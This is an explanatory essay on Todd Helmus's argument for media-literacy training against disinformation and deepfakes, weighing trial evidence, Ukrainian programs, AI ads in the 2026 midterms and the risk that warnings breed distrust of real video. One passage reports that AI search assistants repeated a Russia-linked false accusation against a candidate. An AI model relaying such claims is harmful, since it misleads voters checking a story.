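# Todd Helmus on media literacy as a defense against disinformation and deepfakes

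## What does Todd Helmus want the public to be taught, and by whom?

Todd Helmus argues that the public should learn to judge sources and should know that AI can fake video, and that this teaching should be one defense among several. He is a senior behavioral scientist at RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, where he studies propaganda, violent extremism and ways to counter both. He trained as a clinical psychologist and worked with US military commands in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the McCain Institute's *Dr. Todd Helmus*, he has also consulted for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

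Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately to influence opinion. People who pass it on without that intent are spreading misinformation. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to appear real. A shallow fake is real footage made misleading by ordinary editing. The usual example is an interview with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, which an editor slowed down so that she seemed drunk. Media literacy is the habit and skill of asking where information comes from, how credible the source is and what purpose it serves.

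Helmus states his position most fully in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), a primer for policymakers that draws on published research and consultations with 12 experts. He reviews five responses to deepfakes: detection (software that judges from a file's content whether it is synthetic), provenance (a tamper-evident record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file), regulation, investigative tools for journalists, and media literacy. He argues for media literacy largely by elimination, saying that because governments and platforms are "unable or unwilling" to limit the reach of disinformation, the consumer's own mind and habits are "the last line of defense."

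The primer has examples of both failings. Texas passed a law in 2019 against deepfakes meant to injure a candidate in the 30 days before an election, and California passed a similar one covering 60 days. Such laws do little about videos from abroad, and courts may strike them down because the US Constitution protects a good deal of false speech. The example of unwillingness is Facebook, which refused to take down the Pelosi clip and reportedly spent only 13 percent of its content-moderation budget on users outside the United States.

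This is a good argument that disinformation will get through, but only trials can show whether teaching helps the people it reaches. Helmus cites some with encouraging results and calls the field "emerging."

### The two tracks

Helmus wants the public to receive two types of teaching. The first is broad media literacy, to counter any kind of disinformation. Children would learn it as part of the primary and secondary school curriculum, and everyone else through short lessons that people can share online. He insists that the lessons be based on evidence.

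Within this track he gives special weight to shallow fakes. They cost almost nothing to make and don't need to look perfect because they confirm what their audience already believes. SMA's *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), the summary of a talk he gave that November to a US defense speaker series, records his view that most fakes are shallow fakes and that these are easy to identify. If so, viewers probably lack the motivation to question them rather than the ability to spot them. The Pelosi clip went viral among conservatives who were inclined to enjoy it, and better detection skills would not have changed that. A lesson about shallow fakes therefore has to get people to question material they like.

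The second track is to warn people directly that deepfakes exist and that propagandists may use them. One method is to make a very good fake and publicize it, as a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did in 2020 with a film of Richard Nixon giving a speech about a moon disaster that never happened. Helmus judged that such films "appear to be meeting their objective" because they had drawn so much media attention. That is weak evidence, since press coverage shows that many people heard about the Nixon film but not how they responded to the next fake they saw.

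He had already recommended a different form of warning. *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* (Posard, Reininger and Helmus, 2021) urged federal and state officials to release simple public service announcements during election cycles about threats to the vote. Such announcements are general warnings, which alert people that some of what they will see may be fake without identifying which items.

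The second track may not need separate lessons, since one trial that Helmus cites found that a general media-literacy course protected people against deepfakes at least as well as a course about deepfakes. In the long term, he also wants the track to make people distrust video that lacks a provenance record.

### Who is to do the teaching

The 2022 primer spreads the work widely:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
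| News organizations, social media platforms, civil society groups | Keep making and distributing educational material |
| State and local governments | Put media literacy into school curricula |
| US Department of Education | Support the development of curricula with proven results, for local school districts to use |
| US Department of State | Support media literacy abroad, especially in regions that Russian propaganda targets heavily, such as Eastern Europe |
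| US Department of Homeland Security and related agencies | Support the development of lessons and other measures that work and can reach large numbers of people |

Platforms and governments are on this list even though their failure to stop disinformation is the reason the list exists. These positions are compatible, because a platform that will not remove a video may still be willing to run a lesson, and a government that cannot ban a false statement can still pay for a textbook. But the last line of defense then depends on money and goodwill that the same institutions can withdraw.

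Many other policy researchers also recommend media literacy. RAND's *A Compendium of Recommendations for Countering Russian and Other State-Sponsored Propaganda*, which Helmus wrote with Marta Kepe in 2021, categorizes the recommendations in other policy reports and assesses which have a consensus behind them. RAND puts the number of reports at 64, but Helmus's slides of the same title, from an August 2021 briefing, put it at 46. By the slides' count, media literacy appears in 24 of the 46 studies, public warnings about propaganda in 19 and fact-checking in 14. The only more common recommendation, found in 26 studies, was for platforms to improve their detection and removal of inauthentic content.

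The 24 recommendations don't show that media literacy training works. They are also far from independent, because most of the 46 studies came from US institutions in 2018 and 2019, and think-tank researchers read one another's work. In the primer, Helmus cites the compendium to show that the recommendation is common, and uses experiments to assess whether training works.

According to the briefing, only 14 states had by then required media literacy in the school curriculum. SMA's 2021 summary of the session describes media literacy as one of the most important tools against disinformation and the one with the least momentum.

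### Training for troops

In 2024 Helmus added soldiers to the groups he wanted taught. *Ukrainian Resistance to Russian Disinformation* (Helmus and Holynska, 2024) examined how Ukraine's government and civil society had fought Russian propaganda and drew lessons for the US military. Russia tells Ukrainian soldiers that resistance is futile and their commanders are untrustworthy. Ukraine has responded in part with training in media literacy and online behavior.

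American forces had no mandatory equivalent, only a 90-minute computer-based course called Influence Awareness. Helmus and Holynska repeat criticism from an article in the US Army War College's journal, which called the course "prefabricated and inflexible" and its media-literacy content "underdeveloped." They see a more serious fault in the course being optional, which probably leaves much of the force without any training. They want a compulsory program for troops deployed and at home bases that covers how to recognize influence attempts and stay safe online.

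Their most vivid evidence concerns the second aim. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence set up fake Facebook pages and profiles around a real military exercise, befriended the participants and questioned them. They identified 150 people, located several battalions and collected phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment. Because the soldiers' mistake was to give away true information rather than to believe false information, a course in judging sources might not have helped them much.

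The Ukrainian evidence is also hard to interpret. Helmus and Holynska think that earlier media-literacy education "likely proved critical" to the public's resilience in 2022, but they report that trust in the government peaked after the invasion. A population united against an invader may reject the invader's propaganda whether or not it has had media-literacy lessons.

### His forecasts and the 2026 midterms

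Helmus published his position between 2022 and 2024, and he based part of it on how hard it was then to make a convincing deepfake video. His example in the primer was a series of TikTok clips that impersonated Tom Cruise. Making them required many hours of real footage, two months of model training, two graphics processors at upward of $5,795 each, a frame-by-frame check for flaws and a talented mimic. Helmus, following the analyst Tim Hwang, took some comfort in this because a foreign government would have to plan months ahead, events might make the plan obsolete, and Western intelligence services would have time to discover it.

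He repeated the estimate of at least two months in a 2023 interview with NATO DEEP Dive, a podcast from the alliance's education program, though he considered AI-made still images good enough to use already. In the primer, he describes these limits as temporary and predicts that people will one day make highly realistic deepfakes with a smartphone app.

In the same interview, Helmus said domestic political actors would use fake content against their opponents "almost with guaranteed certainty." He said that whether foreign states would do so "depends," because whoever made the video would probably be found out and face diplomatic consequences.

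The domestic forecast came true one election cycle later than many people feared. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized part in misinformation around the 2024 US election, and bad actors mostly circulated staged or misrepresented images. This fits Helmus's emphasis on cheap fakes rather well.

The use of AI-made political ads then grew sharply. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university-based group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the 2024 campaigns. In the 2026 midterm cycle, it had found 33 such ads by May and at least 164 by early September, figures it considers an undercount (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its count through October 11 was 220 videos, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose that they contained AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million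 on AI-made ads*, 2026). According to the journalism institute Poynter, spending reached $187 million by the end of the cycle, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). It would be hard to produce this many ads if each video took two months of skilled work.

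The Wesleyan count of $187 million takes in any ad made partly with AI, including one that uses a generated handshake in place of stock footage, so it doesn't measure deepfake disinformation. The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, are at the other end of the range. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, in which a computer-altered Talarico smiles into the camera and calls radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran another that showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

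These ads are an awkward case for media literacy because it teaches people to check first where material comes from, and these came from candidates or party committees. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognize an ad as AI and still absorb its false claim. He also said voters may be tempted to give up and believe nothing.

Helmus's hesitation about foreign states has held up less well. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X and falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The operation was exposed quickly,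 as Helmus had predicted. But the same group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024, and being publicly identified then did not stop it from trying again.

The episode also exposed a problem that the 2022 primer does not cover. The morning after the video came out, Google's AI Overview and Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the false claim to people who asked about it. A voter who looked the story up, as a media-literacy lesson recommends, could have come away more convinced. The citations under Google's answer did not mention the matter, but only a reader who opened them would have found that out.

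### What became of the federal bodies

The federal part of the plan has fared badly. Helmus and Holynska expected the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose mission was to coordinate the government's work against foreign propaganda, to play a critical role in any future conflict. They noted reports in 2024 that the center and the Army's psychological operations forces faced cuts, perhaps an "existential threat." The center had been dismantled by September 2026, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026).

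Its closure was part of wider cuts. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the cuts, writes that the Trump administration dismantled centers that tracked foreign influence, reduced the budgets of relevant agencies and dismissed staff ahead of the midterms. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, likewise write that the government may have lost much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

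The administration disagrees. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, accuses the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta rejects the charge, though she has a stake in the dispute because she helped run the research partnership that Rogers calls the proxy. In his primer, Helmus anticipates constitutional objections to laws against deepfakes, but he does not anticipate that officials would come to see counter-disinformation work itself as a threat to free speech.

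Schools are less exposed to this because Helmus assigned the curriculum to state and local governments, with the federal government in a supporting role. The idea of public education as national defense also still has advocates. Two weeks before the midterms, Kedian (2026) argued in *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too* that helping Americans understand covert foreign influence should be part of defending the country.

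## What does media-literacy training achieve?

Short media-literacy lessons can help people tell true material from false, but the gains are usually modest and tend to shrink within weeks. Longer courses may have more lasting effects, though far fewer people take them.

The most useful measure of success is discernment, the gap between how often people believe true items and how often they believe false ones. If someone believes 80 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones, their discernment is 40 points. A lesson that cuts belief in false headlines to 20 percent without changing belief in true ones raises discernment to 60. If it lowers both figures by 20 points, discernment stays at 40, because the person believes fewer headlines but is no better at telling true from false. Some researchers use ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), participants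 rated the credibility of news posts on a five-point scale, and discernment was their average rating for pictures with accurate captions minus their average for pictures with misleading ones.

A study that records only reactions to false material can't distinguish better judgment from general suspicion. Helmus's own trial has this problem.

### The 2020 RAND trial

RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020), by Helmus, James Marrone, Marek Posard and Danielle Schlang, reports one of the first randomized trials to use actual Russian propaganda. The researchers showed more than 1,500 Facebook users political memes from Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election. Some participants saw a label that revealed the Russian source, and some watched a short media-literacy video. The researchers then asked participants whether they would "like" or share each meme.

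The memes provoked strong reactions along party lines, and people who felt very positive about a meme were more likely to say they would like or share it. Across the whole sample, the source label reduced likes for pro-US memes and had no other significant effect on liking or sharing. The label had more effect on two groups that the researchers defined largely by news habits. The Partisan Left read the *New York Times*, and the Partisan Right followed Fox News or far-right outlets. Both groups reacted less emotionally to memes that matched their politics, and liked them less, once they knew Russia had made them.

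The video had a narrower effect, reducing likes for pro-US and right-leaning memes among the Partisan Right. ScienceAlert reports that it had no such effect on left-leaning users.

The size of the effect is less clear. IREX, the educational organization whose material the trial used, says that less than two minutes of it made partisans on both sides 8 to 17 percent less likely to like a Russian meme. IREX has an interest in the result, and its claim about both sides doesn't match the finding it quotes from the RAND report, which concerns the Partisan Right alone. The range may also include the effect of the source label. If the figures are relative reductions, a 17 percent drop would turn 30 likes per hundred views into about 25.

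Helmus told ScienceAlert that partisans have "a lot of room for improvement" because they react so strongly to begin with. That is plausible, partly because training can't make someone less likely to like a meme they would never have liked anyway.

These results don't establish that the video improved anyone's judgment, because likes would have dropped in the same way if viewers had just become reluctant to like anything political. According to ScienceAlert, participants also rated real and false news headlines, but the findings RAND highlights are about the memes. Sorting memes like these into true and false doesn't work well, since a patriotic meme may contain no false statement and deceive people only about who posted it. A better test would be whether people still liked the same sentiment when it came from an American.

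The trial points to a practical advantage of lessons over labels, which is that a lesson, if it works, also applies to posts that nobody has traced to Russia. Somebody has to trace a post before anyone can label it, and by then it may have spread widely. Helmus and his co-authors doubted that labeling every source was feasible.

### Tips for spotting false news

Helmus's primer also cites a 2020 trial in which Andrew Guess, Michael Lerner and colleagues tested Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News" in the United States and India. This trial is stronger evidence because they measured belief in both mainstream and false news. People who read the tips believed false headlines less. They also believed mainstream headlines less, but by a smaller amount, so they were better at telling the two apart.

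The tips widened the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 percent in the US sample and by 17.5 percent in a highly educated online sample in India. These figures are relative increases in the gap, not the share of additional headlines people judged correctly. The tips had no effect in a representative sample from a largely rural part of northern India, where social media use was much lower.

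The rural result matters for Helmus's plan because he wants the State Department to support media literacy abroad. A lesson that works on American Facebook users may not help people with different habits and schooling, so each country would need its own trials.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* that the effects of the Facebook tips did not persist. This slightly understates the results, because Guess's team still measured a gain in the United States several weeks later, though not in India. Kamali's team also cites Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. Voters faced this danger when AI search tools repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. A lesson that tells people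 to look things up therefore also needs to teach them how to judge what they find.

### General lessons or lessons about deepfakes?

A randomized trial by Yoori Hwang, Ji Youn Ryu and Se-Hoon Jeong (2021) found that a general media-literacy course was at least as protective as one about deepfakes. According to Helmus's 2022 primer, this was true for traditional disinformation as well as for deepfakes. If the result holds up, schools wouldn't need to rewrite their courses whenever the technology changed.

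Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, seem to find the opposite. In an online experiment, they showed US residents a warning about deepfakes, a set of tips for identifying them, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved people's ability to detect deepfakes and their confidence that they could. Video was the best format for making people feel that they understood AI.

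The two results conflict less than they appear to. Hwang's team studied how well people resisted a deceptive message, whereas Huang and Hu studied whether people could recognize a fake. Viewers can recognize a fake and still accept its claim, as Travis Ridout said of political ads, or reject the claim without noticing that the video is synthetic. Huang and Hu also compared tips with a warning, which provides much less instruction than a course in judging sources.

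Participants took the test again a week later, and their detection accuracy remained high "across the board." This is encouraging, but if people who had seen only a warning were by then doing as well as those who had received tips, the tips had lost their advantage. In some conditions, participants' confidence and their sense that they understood AI fell even though their accuracy held up, so surveys that ask people how well they can spot fakes are a poor substitute for testing them.

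Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, came closer to testing the Hwang result directly. They randomly assigned people to read tips about AI-made images, general media-literacy tips or nothing. Their main finding was that the specific tips improved discernment, which supports teaching people about AI images specifically.

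The best way to teach people to spot deepfakes is less settled. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel tested five lessons on 1,200 Americans: a written one, an illustrated one, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how deepfakes work. The best lesson improved discernment by up to 13 percentage points. The project's summary, *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, reports that the written and illustrated lessons produced significant immediate gains, which were smaller after two weeks. No lesson significantly reduced trust in real images, although the study used only ten real images.

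Other researchers have found that such training does somewhat reduce trust in real pictures. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Kamali and colleagues summarize, taught people to spot AI-made portraits. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on fake faces and fell by 5 on real ones. Discernment still improved by about 15 points, so the training was worthwhile on balance, but some of the improvement came from people calling more faces fake.

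Kamali and colleagues avoided that problem with a more intensive lesson. They tested 32 US intelligence analysts, who each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute expert talk and then judged 40 more. The expert showed them 50 AI-made images and seven real ones, and pointed out errors such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. Half the analysts judged one set of 40 first and half judged the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't explain the result.

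The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72 percent. Most of the improvement came from real images, on which they gained 14.2 points. The group was small, so the true gain on real images could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Every analyst received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 40 pictures. Even if all of it came from the talk, a live session for professionals is very different from a lesson that voters watch on their phones. Kamali's team also cites Bray and colleagues (2023), who found no significant improvement when they gave people a written checklist without examples or feedback.

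Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, they write that teaching people to look for specific visual flaws has proved largely ineffective, and propose training people to use their overall impression of a face instead. The choice of images probably explains some of this disagreement. A portrait has few places for errors to show, while Kamali's set included full-body and group pictures, which have more hands, objects and background where errors can appear.

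Tips about visual flaws also go out of date. In 2018, researchers reported that people in deepfake videos didn't blink at a normal rate, and deepfake makers corrected this within weeks. A viewer who had learned to watch for blinking would then have been easier to fool. The habit of asking who posted a video doesn't go out of date the same way, which is a better reason to put general lessons first than a single trial from 2021. Specific tips can still help if someone keeps them current and people don't treat the absence of flaws as proof that an image is real.

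Neither type of lesson does much good if people don't use it. *Closing the Motivation Gap* included an infographic that taught people to use reverse image search to check where a picture had appeared before. Its main finding was that incentives improved both discernment and checking. Geissler and colleagues note that such checks take time and mental effort, and that people have to repeat them for every suspect image. Nobody pays voters to do this, so shallow fakes still pose a problem of motivation.

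### Reach and staying power in Ukraine

Media-literacy training has also been tested outside the laboratory, in Ukraine. IREX began a program there called Learn to Discern in 2015, with Canadian government funding, to teach people to separate fact from fiction and recognize foreign manipulation. Helmus and Holynska report that it reached 15,000 people through in-person events in six months, as well as 90,000 of their friends and relatives and some 2.5 million people who saw its announcements and billboards. These groups received very different amounts of teaching, and people who only saw a billboard were hardly trained at all.

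The best evidence that the training had lasting effects comes from IREX's own evaluation. Eighteen months after the course, participants still scored higher than a comparison group, including 13 percent higher on identifying disinformation. None of the short lessons discussed above has been shown to work for nearly that long. But IREX chose a comparison group that resembled the participants instead of assigning people to the course at random. People who choose to take a course on propaganda may already be more careful readers than others of the same age and education, so some of the difference may have existed before the course began.

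IREX later moved part of its teaching online, offering short courses to take during a coffee break and naming them by length, from "espresso" to "cappuccino with croissant." By January 31, 2024, more than 250,000 people had tried the training and about 17,000, or roughly 7 percent, had completed it. Those who stopped early may have learned something, but the 250,000 shouldn't all be counted as trained.

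In 2023, more than 88,000 Ukrainians took a national media-literacy test, and only 13,000, about 15 percent, passed. The test was voluntary, so those who took it were probably more interested in the subject than the average Ukrainian.

Survey results are more encouraging. Detector Media, a Ukrainian organization that monitors disinformation, found that the share of adults with above-average media literacy on its index rose from 55 percent in 2020 to 81 percent in 2022. Training may have contributed, but Ukraine also shut down three pro-Russian television channels in 2021, and Russia's 2022 invasion complicates this comparison, as it does the rest of the Ukrainian evidence.

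Helmus and Holynska give media literacy considerable credit, but they concede that the outcomes of such broad efforts are difficult to assess with scientific accuracy. They found few attempts to measure how individual programs had changed attitudes or behavior. A representative of one civil society group told them that the group could measure only its reach, because polls are expensive for a small organization.

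They also say Russian propaganda may work cumulatively. People are more likely to believe a false claim after hearing it repeatedly, even if someone debunked it at the start. If that is happening in Ukraine, the effects of a single course would have to last through years of repetition, and an evaluation after 18 months may be too early to show whether they do.

### Can training reach enough people?

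Critics of media literacy object that it is slow and expensive to provide on a large scale, and the Ukrainian figures support them. At the pace of its first six months, Learn to Discern would have needed a decade to train 300,000 people in person, less than 1 percent of the population. By late 2023, IREX had reached 2,127 schools, about 15 percent of the total. Progress was this slow even though Ukraine had foreign funding, an active civil society and an obvious enemy. American school districts have less reason to hurry, and a new curriculum takes much longer to produce its first graduates than an election campaign lasts.

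Helmus proposes supplementing schools with short lessons that people can share online. He and his co-authors made the same argument in 2020, when they described lessons on social media as cheap and easy to scale up. The proposal is reasonable on cost, since a video of under two minutes needs no teacher or classroom, and a platform can show it to millions of people the week before a vote.

Online media-literacy training is weaker on results than on reach. The online courses in Ukraine produced about as many graduates as the first six months of in-person events, though they attracted many times more people. The benefits of a short lesson also tend to fade, so platforms would have to keep repeating it. That would still be cheap, but viewers might learn to skip it as they skip advertisements.

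Short lessons may be most useful as reminders for people who have already taken a full course. School would build the habit of checking sources, and a brief video before an election would remind people to do it. Helmus's proposal allows this combination, but the trials he cites tested lessons on their own.

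## Does warning people about deepfakes make them distrust real video?

General warnings about deepfakes make people more likely to reject real videos, and in the most direct experiment the warnings didn't help people recognize fakes. This is a problem for the second track of Helmus's plan, which consists largely of such warnings. It also bears on his idea that lessons might one day have to encourage people to mistrust video without a provenance record.

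### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron proposed the idea of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, liars find it easier to denounce real recordings as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes. Even an accurate warning about deepfakes can therefore help a politician who wants to dismiss a real video as fake.

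Politicians were making such denials before deepfakes were convincing. Helmus notes in his 2022 primer that Donald Trump called the *Access Hollywood* tape "fake" in 2017. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), a law review article, recounts that Trump falsely claimed during the 2024 campaign that photos of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were fake. Other people sincerely mistake real video for fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye."

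Helmus follows the researcher Christoffer Waldemarsson in naming four dangers of deepfakes: they could manipulate elections, worsen social divisions, lower trust in institutions and undermine journalism. He includes the liar's dividend under the danger to journalism, because people can use it to discredit accurate reporting they dislike.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the tactic works. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses attributed to the politicians. Falsely calling a story fake won back some support when the scandal was presented as text, and it worked better than apologizing or staying silent. It mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video.

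Claiming that real video is fake has also failed in court, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*. Judges and lawyers have long experience with forgeries, and a court can demand evidence for the claim. Voters scrolling through a feed can't do that. Their trust in video probably protected them in the Schiff experiments, but Helmus thinks that trust may have to weaken.

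### The proposal to encourage mistrust

Helmus assumes that people trust video as a record of something that happened. He argues that convincing deepfakes will inevitably erode this trust as they become easier and cheaper to make. He concludes that, in the long term, media-literacy lessons "might need to sow mistrust" in video without a provenance record and encourage trust in video that has one. He adds that "this erosion might be a necessary facet of a media-literate public."

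Helmus qualified his point with "might" and "long term", so he was not telling teachers in 2022 to make their students doubt everything they watched. He expects trust in video to decline anyway and wants to direct the doubt toward footage that nobody can trace. This is easier to defend than blanket suspicion, but it is still a strange thing to want when he also lists the public's declining trust as a danger.

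His first premise may already be out of date. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. This suggests that many people no longer need to hear that deepfakes exist. The survey doesn't refute him, though, because people can worry about fakes in general and still believe the next clip they see.

### What the experiments found

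Helmus cites an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick to support the claim that deepfakes lower trust in the media. They showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The full version ends by revealing that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. The other two, lasting 4 and 26 seconds, leave out the reveal. Vaccari and Chadwick then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult.

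They found no evidence that the shortened versions deceived people, but many viewers were left unsure, and those viewers had less trust in news on social media. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is the weakest finding, because the researchers could randomly assign which video people saw but not whether they were left unsure. People who already distrusted social media may have been more likely to answer "don't know."

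This experiment is about deepfakes, not warnings. If any version resembles a public warning, it is the full one, which left fewer people unsure. In their own summary, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick recommend measures to raise people's trust in good information.

Helmus relies on *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) for the effect of general warnings, citing it in a note as showing that they make people see false headlines as less accurate. The study did find this, but it also found that a general warning lowered belief in true headlines, which the note leaves out.

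The researchers recruited 2,994 Americans online in May 2017. Most of them rated nine political headlines, six false and three true, on a four-point accuracy scale. Some first saw a general warning modeled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the drop for true headlines could depend on which three the researchers chose. In Andrew Guess's trial of the tips themselves, ratings fell more for false headlines than for true ones.

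Fact-checkers' tags worked much better. A "Disputed" tag lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.24 points and a "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34, with no measurable loss of belief in true headlines. The warning also did less harm alongside tags. Its estimated effect on true headlines was close to zero among people who saw some headlines tagged "Rated false," perhaps because they assumed that somebody had checked the untagged headlines.

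Ternovski and his co-authors tested warnings about deepfakes in two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a message above the clip warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

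Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the clip was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning raised suspicion of the real video more. But it also gives no evidence that the warning helped people tell the two apart.

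The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promises to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning was true, but it raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also caused a 14.1-percentage-point drop in the share who correctly agreed that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion.

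Ternovski and colleagues caution against applying this result to every way of informing people about deepfakes. The warning they tested was alarming and appeared directly above the clip, but most people hear about deepfakes long before they see a suspicious video. The effect may fade in the meantime, or repeated news coverage may strengthen it. Political deepfakes were also rare in 2020, and people who have since watched many AI-made campaign ads may respond differently.

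The Romney experiment also casts doubt on Helmus's premise about face value. Among people who saw no warning, only 29.9 percent disagreed that the clip was a deepfake. The clip was surprising, and the question may have suggested the idea of a deepfake, but most of these viewers did not take the video at face value.

Media-literacy lessons can have the same side effect as warnings. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true information as well as false claims.

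Better training design may prevent this distrust. Chen's team found that their training made people more likely to call real faces fake, and suspected this was because the training material lacked real faces. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* reports this explanation and argues that brief tips about a few reliable visual flaws can avoid the problem. That fits with Huang and Hu's finding that tips improved detection. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun also reports that written information and interactive games helped people spot political deepfakes. The Nixon moon-disaster film, which Helmus offers as a model, shows people a fake without real footage to compare it with.

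### When a warning causes more errors than it prevents

Discernment is a good measure of skill, but it can rise while people make more mistakes. In an invented example, people believe 90 percent of real videos and 60 percent of fakes. A warning cuts these figures to 75 and 40 percent, so discernment, the gap between them, rises from 30 points to 35. But if 5 of every 100 videos are fake, the warning also raises the number people misjudge from about 13 to about 26 per 100.

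| Errors per 100 videos | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos that people reject (out of 95) | 9.5 | 23.75 |
| Fakes that people believe (out of 5) | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 12.5 | 25.75 |

The warning prevents one error and causes more than 14. Real videos are so much more common than fakes that even a modest loss of belief in them outweighs a larger improvement in spotting fakes.

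If a warning lowers belief in real videos by *a* and belief in fakes by *b*, and *p* is the share of videos that are fake, then the warning adds *a*(1 − *p*) errors and removes *bp*. It reduces total errors only if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the example, this threshold is 15/35, so the warning helps only if more than 43 percent of videos are fake.

This assumes that rejecting a real video does as much harm as believing a fake one, but the harms could be very different. If 5 percent of videos are fake, the warning in the example would be worthwhile if believing a fake were more than about 14 times as harmful as rejecting a real video. A forged video that sets off a riot might be that harmful, but a faked celebrity clip would not be.

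Applying the same formula to the published effects gives only a rough estimate, because a small change on a rating scale may not change what anyone believes. The results from Clayton's team and from the first Ternovski experiment both give a threshold of about 60 percent, and few people see feeds with that much fake material. A general warning makes more sense just before a period when fakes are likely to be unusually common, or for people such as fact-checkers who mostly see suspicious material.

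### Real footage without a record

Helmus's long-term proposal would do better than a general warning if enough genuine videos carried a provenance record. In the same invented example, suppose the lesson doesn't change belief in videos with a valid record, and no fake has one. If half of all genuine videos have one, the lesson lowers average belief in real videos by 7.5 points instead of 15, and the threshold share of fakes drops from 43 percent to 27. If 5 percent of videos were fake, about 93 percent of genuine videos would need a record before the lesson reduced the total number of errors. That requirement is a strong reason to treat the proposal as long-term, as Helmus does.

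Even an average of 93 percent doesn't show who is harmed by the remaining errors. Helmus acknowledges that provenance works only if the person filming has turned it on at the time. A news agency can equip and train its photographers, but a passerby who films a police beating on an old phone can't add a provenance record afterward, and that video may be the only footage of the event.

Some witnesses will also have good reasons to leave the feature off. The system Helmus describes can show when and where someone took a picture and with what type of device. This reassures viewers, but it could also help a violent government find the person who was filming. And once the public has learned to distrust video without this record, an official shown in such footage could discredit it by pointing out that the record is missing, without having to claim that the video is a deepfake.

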